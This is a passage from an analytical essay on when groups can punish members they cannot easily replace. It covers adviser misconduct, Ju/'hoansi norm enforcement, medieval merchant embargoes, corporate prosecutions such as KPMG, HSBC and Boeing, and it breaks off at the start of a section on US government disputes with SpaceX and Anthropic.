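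Egan and colleagues counted only disclosures that clearly indicated wrongdoing, such as a complaint that ended in a settlement. By this measure, about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Among currently registered advisers with such a record, 38% had more than one offence. If offences had occurred at random, less than 7% would have had more than one.

Many firms did act against misconduct. Matvos and Seru's later summary, *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (2019), reports job turnover of 48% a year among advisers with recent misconduct and 19% among the rest. Advisers whose misconduct cost more were also more likely to lose their jobs. But Egan and colleagues found that 44% of those who lost their jobs after misconduct were working in the industry again within a year. They were out of work longer than other advisers who changed jobs, and they moved to firms that paid about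 10% less.

The new employers could easily have checked these advisers' records, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why they hired them. These firms also tended to employ more people with misconduct records and were less likely to fire anyone for a new offence. This suggests that some employers minded misconduct less than others. Egan and colleagues call this "matching" between firms and advisers, and it weakens the discipline that stricter firms impose.

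Ignorance may still matter, because some customers may not know that the records exist or how to read them. Misconduct was more common at firms that advised ordinary households, and in counties with older and less educated populations, though Egan and colleagues accept that this evidence is not conclusive.

They also checked whether their results came from comparing offenders with an unusual group of job-changers. When a firm closes, all its advisers have to look for work, whatever their record or performance. The results for advisers from closed firms were much the same.

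An adviser doesn't need to be indispensable to escape in this way. The United States has over 650,000 registered advisers, and a firm can replace one without much trouble. Firms could fire an offender and often benefited from doing so, but being fired hurt the adviser much less than it would have if other firms had also refused to hire him.

Some offenders also keep their jobs because they resemble their bosses. Matvos and Seru report that 54% of male advisers kept their jobs the year after misconduct, compared with 45% of female advisers. Differences in productivity did not explain the gap, and the women's misconduct was, if anything, less costly to their firms. At firms with no female executives, women were 32 percentage points more likely than men to lose their jobs after misconduct. At firms with equal numbers of male and female executives, there was no evidence of a gap. Researchers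 using a survey could easily mistake this favouritism for tolerance of valuable employees.

### Bands that restrain their strongest members

In the example of the five hunters, each of the other four could judge the best hunter only by how much meat he brought in. But they could also act together to make him share more. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argues that many small societies stay egalitarian because ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them, which he calls a reverse dominance hierarchy. The group may begin with criticism or ridicule, then disobey or desert a would-be boss, and in extreme cases exile or kill him.

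The most detailed evidence on how this works comes from Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*. The Ju/'hoansi live in the Kalahari, in Botswana and Namibia. In the mid-1970s, those Wiessner studied got at least 90% of their food by hunting and gathering, and they shared it widely. She took notes on 308 conversations in 1974 and 1996–97, of which 171 included criticism of someone's behaviour and 22 included praise.

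Losing a member can harm a Ju/'hoan camp. Where people live depends on kinship, rights to land and a history of cooperation, so replacements are hard to find. Because the whole camp shares meat, driving out a productive hunter leaves everyone with less. Even someone who produces little may look after children or have useful ties with people elsewhere. Critics therefore usually tried to change a person's behaviour without driving them out for good.

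High standing did not protect people from criticism. Wiessner asked camp members whom they considered "strong", a term for people skilled in persuasion who were usually also good hunters, gatherers, musicians or healers. About a quarter of the adults qualified, and they drew criticism about twice as often as people of average standing did. She suggests that strong people invited criticism by being domineering, and that those who produced more also faced more demands to share.

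The strong usually put up with mockery or made amends. One respected leader, who owned cattle, listened in silence when people attacked him for not sharing meat. He later said that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and gave the meat away. The Ju/'hoansi also guarded against unfair attacks, and told people who complained out of jealousy to be quiet.

Wiessner examined what happened after each case of criticism. She distinguished complaints by individuals from those by coalitions, which she defined as three or more people acting together.

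| Outcome | Individuals (43 cases) | Coalitions (128 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The target heard but did not visibly respond | 27 | 39 |
| The target took or considered corrective action | 4 | 18 |
| The critics rallied group opinion | 0 | 44 |
| Others refused to share or interact | 0 | 5 |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 |
| The group ostracized the target | 0 | 2 |

The table gives only modest support for Wiessner's conclusion that criticism has more force when it comes from a group than from an individual. Targets took or considered corrective action in 14% of coalition cases and 9% of individual ones, a small difference given the number of cases. The gap in other responses is larger, but much of it comes from cases where the critics rallied opinion, which may not have changed the target's behaviour. Coalitions and individuals also complained about different things. Wiessner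 treats her figures as descriptive because she did not choose conversations at random and one offence could produce several.

People often held back from criticizing someone to avoid driving them away. Everyone present joined the criticism in only 43 of the 128 coalition cases. In others, some stayed silent so that the target would have enough support to remain in the camp. When the whole group joined in, the criticism was often harsh and meant to expel someone or depose a leader.

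Two cases show how a valuable member can survive serious opposition. In the first, people severely condemned one of the best hunters in the area because they believed he had committed incest. He voluntarily went into exile with his family in nearby hills, where close relatives visited and stayed with him. By 1996, he was living in the community again and people respected him. His skill may have helped, but so may his relatives and the two decades that had passed. In the second, a village drove out a family, mainly over complaints about the wife's conduct, and welcomed back the husband and children after she died.

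In the other case, villagers spent months trying to depose an ageing leader who they said was taking more than his share and hiding what he had. Whenever his reputation was about to reach a new low, he killed a large animal and shared the meat, or gave a brilliant performance for tourists, and won back his influence. He died before they could remove him. This case is the closest to the example of the five hunters, because he regained support by providing things the others wanted. But his need to keep regaining it suggests that criticism still restrained him.

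Anthropologists and economists disagree about how much punishment of this kind contributes to cooperation. Some propose that people punish wrongdoers even when they will never benefit from it themselves, a tendency they call strong reciprocity. Wiessner finds some support for this, although only 11 of the 124 cases of group punishment she assessed had bad consequences for the punishers. Guala, a philosopher of the social sciences, questions what the experiments behind the theory show about cooperation outside the laboratory.

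Wiessner's observations of lazy and stingy people fit Guala's doubts fairly well. The Ju/'hoansi seldom criticized anyone for working too little. Instead, those who did had lower standing, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. Others limited their dealings with them without having to organize a punishment.

The Ju/'hoansi may also be a poor guide to other foragers. In *The Evolution of Equality*, McCall and Widerquist (2015) examine how societies that anthropologists have classed as egalitarian differ, and note that some researchers have treated the Ju/'hoansi as the standard case. Wiessner thinks the Ju/'hoansi's informal methods would be inadequate in a larger, less mobile society.

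These methods later became less effective among the Ju/'hoansi. Between 1993 and 2003, amid rapid social change and the spread of alcohol, homicides rose enormously and offenders faced few consequences. Wiessner attributes this lack of consequences to punishment becoming too great a burden for even those most willing to punish. The government began to support councils of traditional leaders to deal with offenders whom the community could no longer restrain.

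## Medieval rulers and merchants: why single refusals failed and joint ones worked

Merchants in medieval Europe came from many towns, so it was harder for them to act together against someone who behaved badly than it is for members of a Ju/'hoan camp, who live side by side. Yet they often needed to restrain the ruler of a foreign city. A ruler gained from foreign trade, chiefly through tolls, but could also seize a visiting merchant's goods or do nothing while townspeople robbed him. In or just before 1241, a dispute over a loan in Boston, England, led English merchants to beat some Flemings and take their money and silver cups. Merchants could seldom retaliate by force, because stone walls gave defenders the advantage, but they could stop trading in the city.

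Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, asked when merchants could protect themselves from a ruler's abuses by staying away. They concluded that withdrawal by the victims alone fails once trade is large, and that merchants then need to agree to withdraw together.

### What the last merchant is worth

Greif's later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model in full. Each year, *x* merchants visit a city, and their trade is worth *f*(*x*) in total. This total rises with the number of merchants until it peaks at *N*, the efficient volume of trade.

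The city collects a share *τ* of the trade in tolls and spends a share *c* on protecting the merchants, so its yearly income is (*τ* − *c*)*f*(*x*). The merchants' own costs are a share *κ* of the trade. Each merchant earns (1 − *τ* − *κ*)*f*(*x*)/*x* if the city protects him. If the city cheats him, he still pays the toll and his costs but receives nothing, so he loses (*τ* + *κ*)*f*(*x*)/*x*. By cheating a fraction *ε* of the merchants, the city saves *εcf*(*x*) on protection. This saving can also represent the value of goods the city seizes.

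Suppose that cheated merchants never return and the others hear nothing about it. Let *γ* be the value today of receiving 1 a year from next year onwards. A city that cheats a fraction *ε* this year and nobody afterwards gets

(*τ* − *c*)*f*(*x*) + *εcf*(*x*) + *γ*(*τ* − *c*)*f*((1 − *ε*)*x*).

As *ε* rises from zero, this total changes at the rate

*cf*(*x*) − *γ*(*τ* − *c*)*xf*′(*x*).

The first term is the immediate saving and the second is the loss of future income. The slope *f*′(*x*) measures how much one more merchant adds to total trade. It is zero at *N*, where *f* peaks, so the second term is also zero and the city gains by cheating. A more patient ruler or a higher toll would not change this, since *γ* and *τ* only multiply a loss of zero.

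For example, let *f*(*x*) be 2,000*x* − *x*², in pounds. Trade then peaks at £1,000,000 with 1,000 merchants. They bring £1,000 each on average, but if one leaves, the total falls by only £1 because the others take over nearly all his business. Let the toll be 10%, the cost of protection 8% and *γ* 9. Cheating one merchant saves the city £80, and its loss depends on which merchants then stay away.

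| Who stays away afterwards | City's loss of future income, valued today |
|---|---|
| The cheated merchant | £0.18 |
| The cheated merchant and 19 others | £72 |
| All but 714 merchants | About £14,700 |
| Everyone | £180,000 |

The city would lose its whole income of £20,000 a year without the merchants, but it would lose almost nothing if any one of them left. Unlike the exploiter in the first section's example, it wouldn't need to find a new partner, because the remaining merchants would take over the trade. A party can therefore be powerful because it can replace each of its partners, even if it couldn't replace all of them together. Knowing how much it depends on them as a group is little help in judging whether any one of them can restrain it.

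The result depends on what the city saves by cheating a merchant. The model assumes that it saves the average cost of protecting a merchant's trade. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, show that the result changes if the city saves only the cost of protecting the trade that would disappear without him. In the example, cheating one merchant would then save the city 8 pence and lose it 18, so his threat to leave would be enough to deter it. They add that the original result returns if the city gains by seizing goods. The model is therefore more convincing about confiscation than about poor protection.

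### News, embargoes and broken ranks

News of the abuse may not be enough to deter the city. If 19 other merchants hear of it and leave too, the city still comes out £8 ahead. Greif and colleagues prove that, at the efficient volume of trade, news cannot deter cheating if the number who hear of it is at most a fixed multiple of the number cheated. The proof treats merchants as so small that the city can always find a small enough group to cheat. With 1,000 actual merchants, the city would no longer profit from cheating one once he and 21 others stayed away. But news travelled slowly, and merchants could disagree about whether a city had broken its word. Those it still treated well would also give up a profitable market by leaving.

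A merchant guild, an association of merchants with its own officers and rules, could help by declaring an embargo. If everyone obeys, the city loses £180,000, more than the £80,000 it would save by cheating all 1,000 merchants at once. In general, a complete embargo deters cheating if *c* is no greater than *γ*(*τ* − *c*). The slope *f*′(*x*) is no longer in the condition because the city's loss now depends on what merchants are worth on average.

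But an embargo also makes each returning merchant more valuable. The first to come back would bring about £2,000 of trade, twice the usual amount. The city would save £160 by cheating him but lose £360 in later income, so he could trust it to treat him well. It might even offer him a lower toll. Others could follow until 714 were trading, the most that individual threats to leave can protect in this example. The city would then have about 92% of its former trade. The prospect of losing £14,700 would still deter it from cheating one merchant, but not from cheating 200, which would save it £16,000.

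In theory, an embargo could hold without enforcement if merchants expected the city to cheat anyone who returned. The city would have no reason to treat returning merchants well if it believed they would leave again anyway. Greif and colleagues find these expectations implausible, because a city desperate for trade would have good reason to welcome the first merchants to return.

A guild can remove a merchant's temptation to return to a town under embargo if it can take away more than he would gain by going back. Many guilds had exclusive rights in their home towns, such as control of retail trade or exemption from tolls, and could withdraw them from a disobedient member. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a ban on trading with another town could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants, and anyone who broke this ostracism owed a fine of 5 shillings. The city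 of Genoa acted as a guild for its own merchants. In 1343, during its embargo of Tabriz, in Persia, a sick Genoese merchant took the shortest way home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to justify the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted the son because he had carried no merchandise.

von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, argue that guilds did not need to punish their members. Guilds usually demanded compensation for the victims and ended the embargo when they received it. A city that expects to settle soon and recover all its trade has little use for a few early returners, and does better to cheat them and then settle. Merchants who foresee this will stay away of their own accord, even though most of them would receive none of the compensation.

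### German merchants and Bruges

Some joint refusals worked without a formal guild. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on the Maghribis, a group of Jewish traders, from 5% to 10%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he removed the increase after a year. The German towns that later formed the Hanse, a loose trading league, had more difficulty acting together because their merchants came from many small places. Their organization in Bruges, the great market for Flemish cloth, used embargoes repeatedly.

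In 1280, the Germans and most other foreign merchants left Bruges for nearby Aardenburg, complaining of mistreatment. Bruges lost much of its foreign trade for two years, and the merchants had to work from a less convenient town. The city then confirmed the Germans' privileges, made concessions on weights and measures, and gave them the right to trade directly with other foreigners. It soon ignored this agreement but continued to respect the rights of other foreign merchants. Greif's chapter attributes the difference to the weakness of the German organization, which had authority only over Germans who were in Bruges and so could not stop others from arriving during an embargo.

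The German towns went further in 1284, after Norwegians plundered one of their ships. They stopped exports of grain and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. When Bremen refused to take part, the other towns barred its merchants from their trading posts abroad.

In 1307, the Germans left Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners. By 1309, the city had agreed to respect their privileges, and it kept its word. Flanders's trade grew for the next fifty years.

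The embargo of 1358 covered the whole of Flanders. The Germans wanted compensation for losses there during the war between England and France, and the Hanse threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant who disobeyed. Bruges tried to break the embargo by offering privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which was outside the Hanse, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. The Germans gave up their main source of Flemish cloth, while grain ran short in Bruges. By the summer of 1360, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*, the Flemings had accepted almost all the German demands. The new privileges were detailed enough to leave little room for one-sided interpretation. Von der Fehr and Harbord list a payment of 4,111 Flemish pounds from Bruges to German merchants that year.

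Greif and colleagues credit the later successes to the towns' growing ability to discipline one another. But Bremen's merchants traded successfully for 74 years after the Hanse expelled the town for refusing to join an embargo, and von der Fehr and Harbord found no other town expelled for that reason. The rarity of expulsion is weak evidence against the threat, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. The Prussian towns' case is better evidence. In 1388, they refused to join another embargo of Flanders and kept trading there under special concessions, yet the Hanse did not expel them.

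That case also fits poorly with von der Fehr and Harbord's theory, because the Prussians broke with the other members even though the Hanse was demanding compensation at the time. Von der Fehr and Harbord themselves say that towns took part when it suited them. The embargoes of Bruges seem to have worked best when most members had something at stake, whatever the guild's formal powers.

Even merchants who agree to withdraw together need to get themselves and their goods out of the ruler's reach. When their organization told merchants in Bruges to leave in 1377–78, the authorities learned of the plan, arrested them and confiscated their goods, and the organization backed down. The embargo of 1388 won 11,100 Flemish pounds in compensation for these events after four years of negotiation, though the Hanse abandoned many of its other demands.

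A successful embargo also doesn't guarantee that the ruler will behave well afterwards. Genoa embargoed Tabriz after the ruler confiscated Genoese goods in 1340. Four years later, he promised to repay the merchants and treat them well, and they flocked back. Robbers then attacked them, killing many and causing losses of 200,000 lire. When a later ruler invited Italian merchants to return, they stayed away because he could offer only a promise.

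### Protection or cartel?

An organization that protects merchants from a ruler can also protect them from competitors. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, argues that guilds sought profits for their members above what open competition would allow, and shared these profits with political elites in return for legal privileges. Von der Fehr and Harbord report that her 2011 book on merchant guilds argues they lasted because they moved resources to influential groups at everyone else's expense. The book also argues that guilds used embargoes to expand their own members' privileges, including tax privileges, and never to make commerce safer for everyone.

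Greif and colleagues reply that a cartel would have reduced trade, whereas trade often grew after merchants won security and the right to organize. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before a 1161 agreement promised security and slightly lowered customs duties. It then rose to 1,057 lire. But this increase is evidence for the value of security more than for the value of guilds, and Greif's chapter says the agreement held because the two sides were political allies.

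They also ask why powerful rulers would have helped foreign merchants organize if guilds only took money from rulers. In the model's example, only 714 merchants can trust the city without joint refusal, and the city earns about £18,400 a year. With a guild that makes the city's promises believable to all 1,000 merchants, it earns £20,000. A ruler may therefore gain by helping merchants organize, even though this lets them act jointly against him if he cheats.

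Ogilvie's answer is that rulers shared the profits. Rulers may also have had administrative reasons. Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the Hanseatic League* (2025) describes how English officials began to treat rival groups of German merchants as one body in the 1260s, and later charged them jointly for repairs to a London gate. Edward I settled the resulting dispute in 1282. He confirmed part of the charge, but exempted the merchants from a local tax and let them elect their own alderman.

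The two views of guilds are partly compatible. Harbord and von der Fehr point out that a guild that could sustain an embargo would not necessarily want the efficient volume of trade, because its members may earn more if fewer merchants share the market. In the example, average trade per merchant is £2,000 minus £1 for each merchant present, so members would like to keep their number as low as possible. They could not keep it below 714, because the city could make trustworthy offers to outsiders until that many merchants were present. But a guild that stopped at 714 would produce no more trade than individual refusal, and each member would handle £1,286 of trade instead of the £1,000 they would handle with 1,000 merchants.

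Greif accepts that something like this happened later. Once the Hanse had secured its members' rights, it used its strength to crush competing groups of merchants, whether or not they were more efficient.

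## Arthur Andersen, KPMG, HSBC and Boeing: punishment when few firms are left

The German merchants ended their embargoes of Bruges when the city made amends, and could start another the next time it cheated them. A government that puts a company out of business can't threaten it again. Yet going out of business is often what a large company fears most from a criminal charge, because a conviction can make it lose its licence, its government contracts or its clients. Each firm that disappears also leaves customers with fewer alternatives, which ought to make officials more reluctant to exclude the next one.

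### Andersen's clients leave

Arthur Andersen was one of five accounting firms big enough to audit the largest multinationals. After its client Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, prosecutors investigated Andersen for destroying Enron documents. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts how contentious plea talks broke down and the Justice Department charged the firm with obstructing justice. A jury convicted it in June 2002. By August it had closed in the United States, according to the Cato Institute. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because of faulty jury instructions.

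Many clients left Andersen before the verdict. Investors need to trust a company's auditor, and a convicted firm could not go on auditing companies listed on American stock markets. A client that stayed risked having to find a new auditor in a hurry, and every departure made staying riskier for the others. The indictment was thus partly like a guild's embargo, because it gave everyone a reason to leave at the same time. But some large clients had left before the indictment became public, so the Enron scandal might have ruined Andersen even without an indictment.

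### KPMG and the number of auditors

KPMG was one of the four remaining large firms. Over six years it had sold tax shelters that produced more than $11 billion in phony losses, and had earned at least $115 million in fees. Gonzales (2005), in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, announced that KPMG had admitted wrongdoing and would pay $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. In such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but promise to drop it later if the company meets certain conditions. If convicted, KPMG would have faced a complete ban on work for public clients, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG settles tax shelter case*. KPMG complied, and prosecutors dropped the charge in January 2007, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

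Gonzales said that convicting an organization can harm innocent workers and others associated with it, and can even affect the national economy. He did not mention the number of auditors, though commentators have often assumed that the government spared KPMG because it did not want to be left with three large ones. The harm to workers would be a concern however many competitors KPMG had. When he mentioned the economy, he may have been thinking partly of the risk of being left with three auditors, but the same concern would apply equally to the sudden failure of any firm that size.

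Regulators tried to reassure KPMG's audit clients. On the day of the agreement, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, expressed confidence in the firm's audits and noted that it audited hundreds of public companies (*Board Issues Statement Regarding Oversight of KPMG*). The stock market regulator's chief accountant pointed out that the case concerned past tax services, which KPMG said it no longer sold (Nicolaisen, 2005, *Statement of Donald Nicolaisen, SEC Chief Accountant, Regarding KPMG LLP Agreement*). These statements are consistent with a fear that clients would rush to leave, as Andersen's had, but they are weaker evidence that officials were considering how few firms were left.

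Andersen's collapse may also have helped KPMG for a reason unrelated to the number of auditors. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability and the Rise of Deferred and Non Prosecution Agreements* argues that defence lawyers used the collapse to persuade prosecutors that they should rarely charge companies. That argument would protect a company regardless of how many competitors it had. Prosecutors later made deferred prosecution agreements with many large companies, which suggests that they applied the lesson of Andersen well beyond auditing.

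KPMG seems to have taken the threat of indictment seriously. Under pressure from prosecutors, it stopped paying the legal fees of former partners and employees they had charged, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been sure of being spared. A judge later dismissed the charges against 13 of the defendants because of the prosecutors' pressure on the firm.

### Why one exclusion makes the next one harder

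A simple calculation shows why the number of auditors should matter, even if it didn't decide the KPMG case. Suppose clients need 100 units of work, split equally among audit firms, and each firm can take on at most 30% more at short notice. The authorities then close one firm.

| Firms at the start | Work the closed firm did | Extra work the others can take | Work nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
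| 5 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | 35 |

If one of *n* equal-sized firms closes and each of the others can expand by a fraction *g*, the share of work left undone is (1 − (*n* − 1)*g*)/*n*, or zero if that is negative. This share rises steeply as *n* falls, because the closed firm was doing more of the work and fewer firms are left to take it over.

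If the authorities would accept 10 units of undone work in order to punish a serious crime, they would close one firm out of five or one out of four, but not one out of three. When only three firms remain, they can work this out too. Closing a guilty firm therefore weakens the threat against every firm that is left, including those that have done nothing wrong so far.

The example probably overstates how much auditing would go undone, since a closed firm's staff can move to its competitors along with its clients. But independence rules bar an auditor from selling certain consulting services to a company it audits, so a multinational that already buys such services from two of the four large firms has only two candidates. If one of those closes, only one is left. The threat becomes credible again if new firms grow large enough to compete, though this can take many years and may need government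 help.

### HSBC and the fear of a crash

The London-based bank HSBC had many competitors that could eventually have taken over most of its business, but officials worried about the damage its sudden failure might do before then.

HSBC's American bank had failed to stop drug traffickers from laundering at least $881 million through it. The wider group had also sent about $660 million in prohibited payments through American banks for customers in sanctioned countries such as Iran and Sudan. In December 2012 HSBC admitted breaking the law and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged none of its employees. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct the decision not to prosecute HSBC.

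The Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended that HSBC plead guilty. In a call on September 4, 2012, the section's chief told other agencies that the department was considering a guilty plea. Britain's bank regulator, the Financial Services Authority, was on the call. Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve and copied the Treasury Secretary. He suggested that American authorities were treating British banks unfairly, and warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble across Europe and Asia.

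On the next call, the British regulators said that even a threat to HSBC's American charter, its licence to operate as a bank, could cause a global financial disaster. They wanted every agency to have contingency plans ready before any prosecution, but they did not argue against prosecution itself.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the agency responsible for that charter, said that after a guilty plea the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking it, and its staff could not rule one out. The disaster the British feared therefore depended partly on a decision the Comptroller had not yet made. The emails that the committee's staff quoted contain no estimate of how likely that disaster was. David Cohen, a Treasury official, later testified that prosecutors had asked for guidance on the effects of a criminal case, and that the Treasury had told them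 it could not offer a meaningful assessment.

On November 7 Attorney General Eric Holder met HSBC's executives, and the Justice Department made them a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a deferred prosecution agreement, with a deadline a week away. HSBC was still negotiating almost a month later. The first draft required executives with failing compliance scores to lose their whole bonus for the year. The final version covered only senior executives and made the loss possible rather than automatic. Once Holder had given up on a guilty plea, prosecutors had less to threaten HSBC with, which may be why it felt able to miss the deadline. But companies commonly win changes to a draft, so this evidence is only suggestive.

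The committee's staff concluded that Holder and other senior officials overruled the money-laundering section because they feared for the financial system. This conclusion calls for some caution because the staff belonged to the party opposed to Holder's administration, and the committee never officially adopted their report. The Justice Department also gave them none of its own records, so their account of its reasons is second-hand, from Treasury officials. The best support for their conclusion is Holder's testimony in March 2013, when he told senators that some banks were difficult to prosecute because they were so large that prosecution could damage the economy. Two months later he said that banks were "not too big to jail" and that people had misconstrued his testimony.

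In August 2012 New York State's Department of Financial Services acted more boldly than the federal agencies. Without waiting for them, it ordered another British bank, Standard Chartered, to answer charges over at least $250 billion in Iranian transactions. The bank risked losing its New York licence and settled eight days later. A state regulator would have been blamed much less than the Treasury or the Federal Reserve for any worldwide damage, so its threat may have been easier to believe. Federal agencies then hurried to finish the HSBC case before New York could act alone again.

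### Boeing breaks its agreement

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the government can threaten to prosecute a company if it breaks the terms, and in Boeing's case the government had to decide whether to carry out that threat. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to the plane's flight-control software. They filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day, in which Boeing admitted responsibility.

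In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put in place an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The Department of Justice's page *United States v. The Boeing Company* covers the rest of the case, up to its dismissal. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea agreement in December, partly over its terms for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to pay $1.1 billion and make further reforms, and it asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

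The department argued that a trial might end in acquittal. The Texas Lawbook reported that O'Connor called this argument "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He also thought the agreement did too little to protect the flying public. But he dismissed the charge in November 2025, ruling that he could not refuse the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest (Fortune, 2025).

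The victims' families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement, as they could after it broke the old one.

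Boeing was as hard to replace in July 2024, when prosecutors were insisting on a guilty plea, as it was in May 2025, when they gave up on one, so its market position can't explain why they changed their minds. It does help explain why even the guilty plea would probably have had few consequences for Boeing beyond the financial ones. A felony conviction can bar a company from government contracts, but Legal Dive reported that the government would almost certainly grant Boeing waivers. Applebaum, a lawyer for some of the families, expected and supported the waivers, though she thought the plea deal was weak. Boeing had $14.8 billion in Pentagon contracts in 2022, according to Airport Technology, and much of its defence work is on its own aircraft, work that only Boeing can do.

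Airlines had little more freedom. Airbus, the only other large supplier, delivered 766 aircraft in 2024 and ended the year with about 8,650 on order, more than eleven years of production at that rate. An airline that gave up on Boeing could lease planes, keep old ones flying or pay someone else for an earlier place in the queue, but few could replace a whole order that way. In the table's terms, there were two firms and *g* was close to zero. Airlines also had a reason to keep Boeing in business, since without it Airbus would have had no serious competitor. In June 2019, three months after regulators grounded the 737 MAX, the owner of British Airways announced that it planned to buy 200 of them.

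The grounding itself was a refusal that worked. Regulators around the world stopped airlines from flying the 737 MAX, and American regulators did not let it return until late 2020, after Boeing changed the software. Regulators could do this even though Boeing had only one large competitor, because they were refusing one model rather than the whole company and could lift the ban once Boeing fixed the problem.

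### Convicted companies that survived

All of this assumes that conviction might destroy a firm. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, examined what happened to publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. He found 51, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, which describes a draft of the paper. Thirty-six were still in business and listed on the same exchange, and eleven had merged or found a buyer on favourable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff attributed none of the failures to the conviction. He concluded that prosecutors should seek convictions much more often.

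His findings are good evidence against treating every large company as another Andersen. They are less informative about the companies prosecutors were most afraid to convict, since those tended to get deferred agreements and so never entered his sample. Andersen and KPMG were partnerships, so neither could have been in it. The sample of 51 is also small given how much harm a failure could do. If conviction destroyed one company in twenty, a sample of that size would still have about a 7% chance of including no such failure. A one-in-twenty risk might be acceptable for a manufacturer with many competitors but not for a bank whose failure could bring down others.

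Markoff makes an exception for companies whose core business would be at risk from a conviction. A manufacturer can keep making things after a conviction, but an audit firm that loses the right to audit public companies loses most of its business. So Markoff and the officials who spared KPMG might have agreed about KPMG, while disagreeing about most other companies that received deferred prosecution agreements.

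Guilty pleas by large banks later provided a more direct test. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in May 2014 to helping American customers evade taxes, and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty soon afterwards to violating sanctions. In 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency markets. UBS pleaded guilty to an earlier interest-rate fraud, after prosecutors decided that it had broken a non-prosecution agreement. None of these banks closed because of its conviction.

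Before accepting the first of these pleas, prosecutors consulted the agencies that could have revoked the banks' licences, and the banks kept them. The stock market regulator waived rules that would have made it harder for convicted banks to raise money or manage mutual funds. The Labor Department let Credit Suisse's affiliates keep managing pension money under special conditions. In the HSBC case, British officials had feared a hearing on the bank's charter, which nobody could rule out. By 2014 officials were settling such questions before the plea, so a conviction no longer threatened to start a run on the bank.

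These cases undermine the claim that a large bank cannot survive a guilty plea, but they do not show that the government could have excluded such a bank. The banks survived partly because regulators had removed the most dangerous consequences in advance. Kara Stein, a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, dissented from some of the 2015 waivers, objecting that the same banks kept breaking the law and receiving waivers.

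A fine can still deter a company that nobody is willing to exclude, if the fine is large enough compared with the gains from the crime. KPMG paid about four times the $115 million in fees it was known to have earned, so it would have expected to lose money by selling the shelters if it had thought its chance of being caught was above one in four. HSBC's payment was a record for its kind, but one analyst estimated that it equaled about five weeks of the bank's income.

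New York's regulator also refused part of a bank's business. It let BNP Paribas keep its licence but barred the New York branch for one year from processing dollar payments for the parts of the bank most involved in the violations. The ban began six months after the plea, which gave customers time to arrange for other banks to handle their payments. In the table, a similar partial ban is possible even with only two firms. Closing one would leave 35 of its 50 units of work undone, because the other could take over only 15. The authorities could therefore bar that firm from up to 30% of its work without leaving any customer unserved.

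## The US government tries to drop SpaceX and Anthropic

In 2025 and 2026 the US government considered dropping two other suppliers that, like Boeing, it would have had trouble giving up. It kept most of its contracts with the rocket company SpaceX after officials reportedly concluded that it could not do without them. It dropped Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, although the military took about seven months to stop using the model.

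The two disputes are worth comparing because they happened under the same president and the Defense Department was a major customer of both companies. Apart from the suppliers' positions, one difference is that the quarrel with SpaceX was about politics and the worst of it passed within a day, whereas Anthropic and the government disagreed over the terms of a contract and neither gave way.

### SpaceX and the Dragon spacecraft

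Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election and then worked in his administration until late May 2025. Soon after leaving, he attacked Trump's budget bill. On June 5 Trump suggested that he could end the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. He withdrew the threat about five hours later, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs* (2025).

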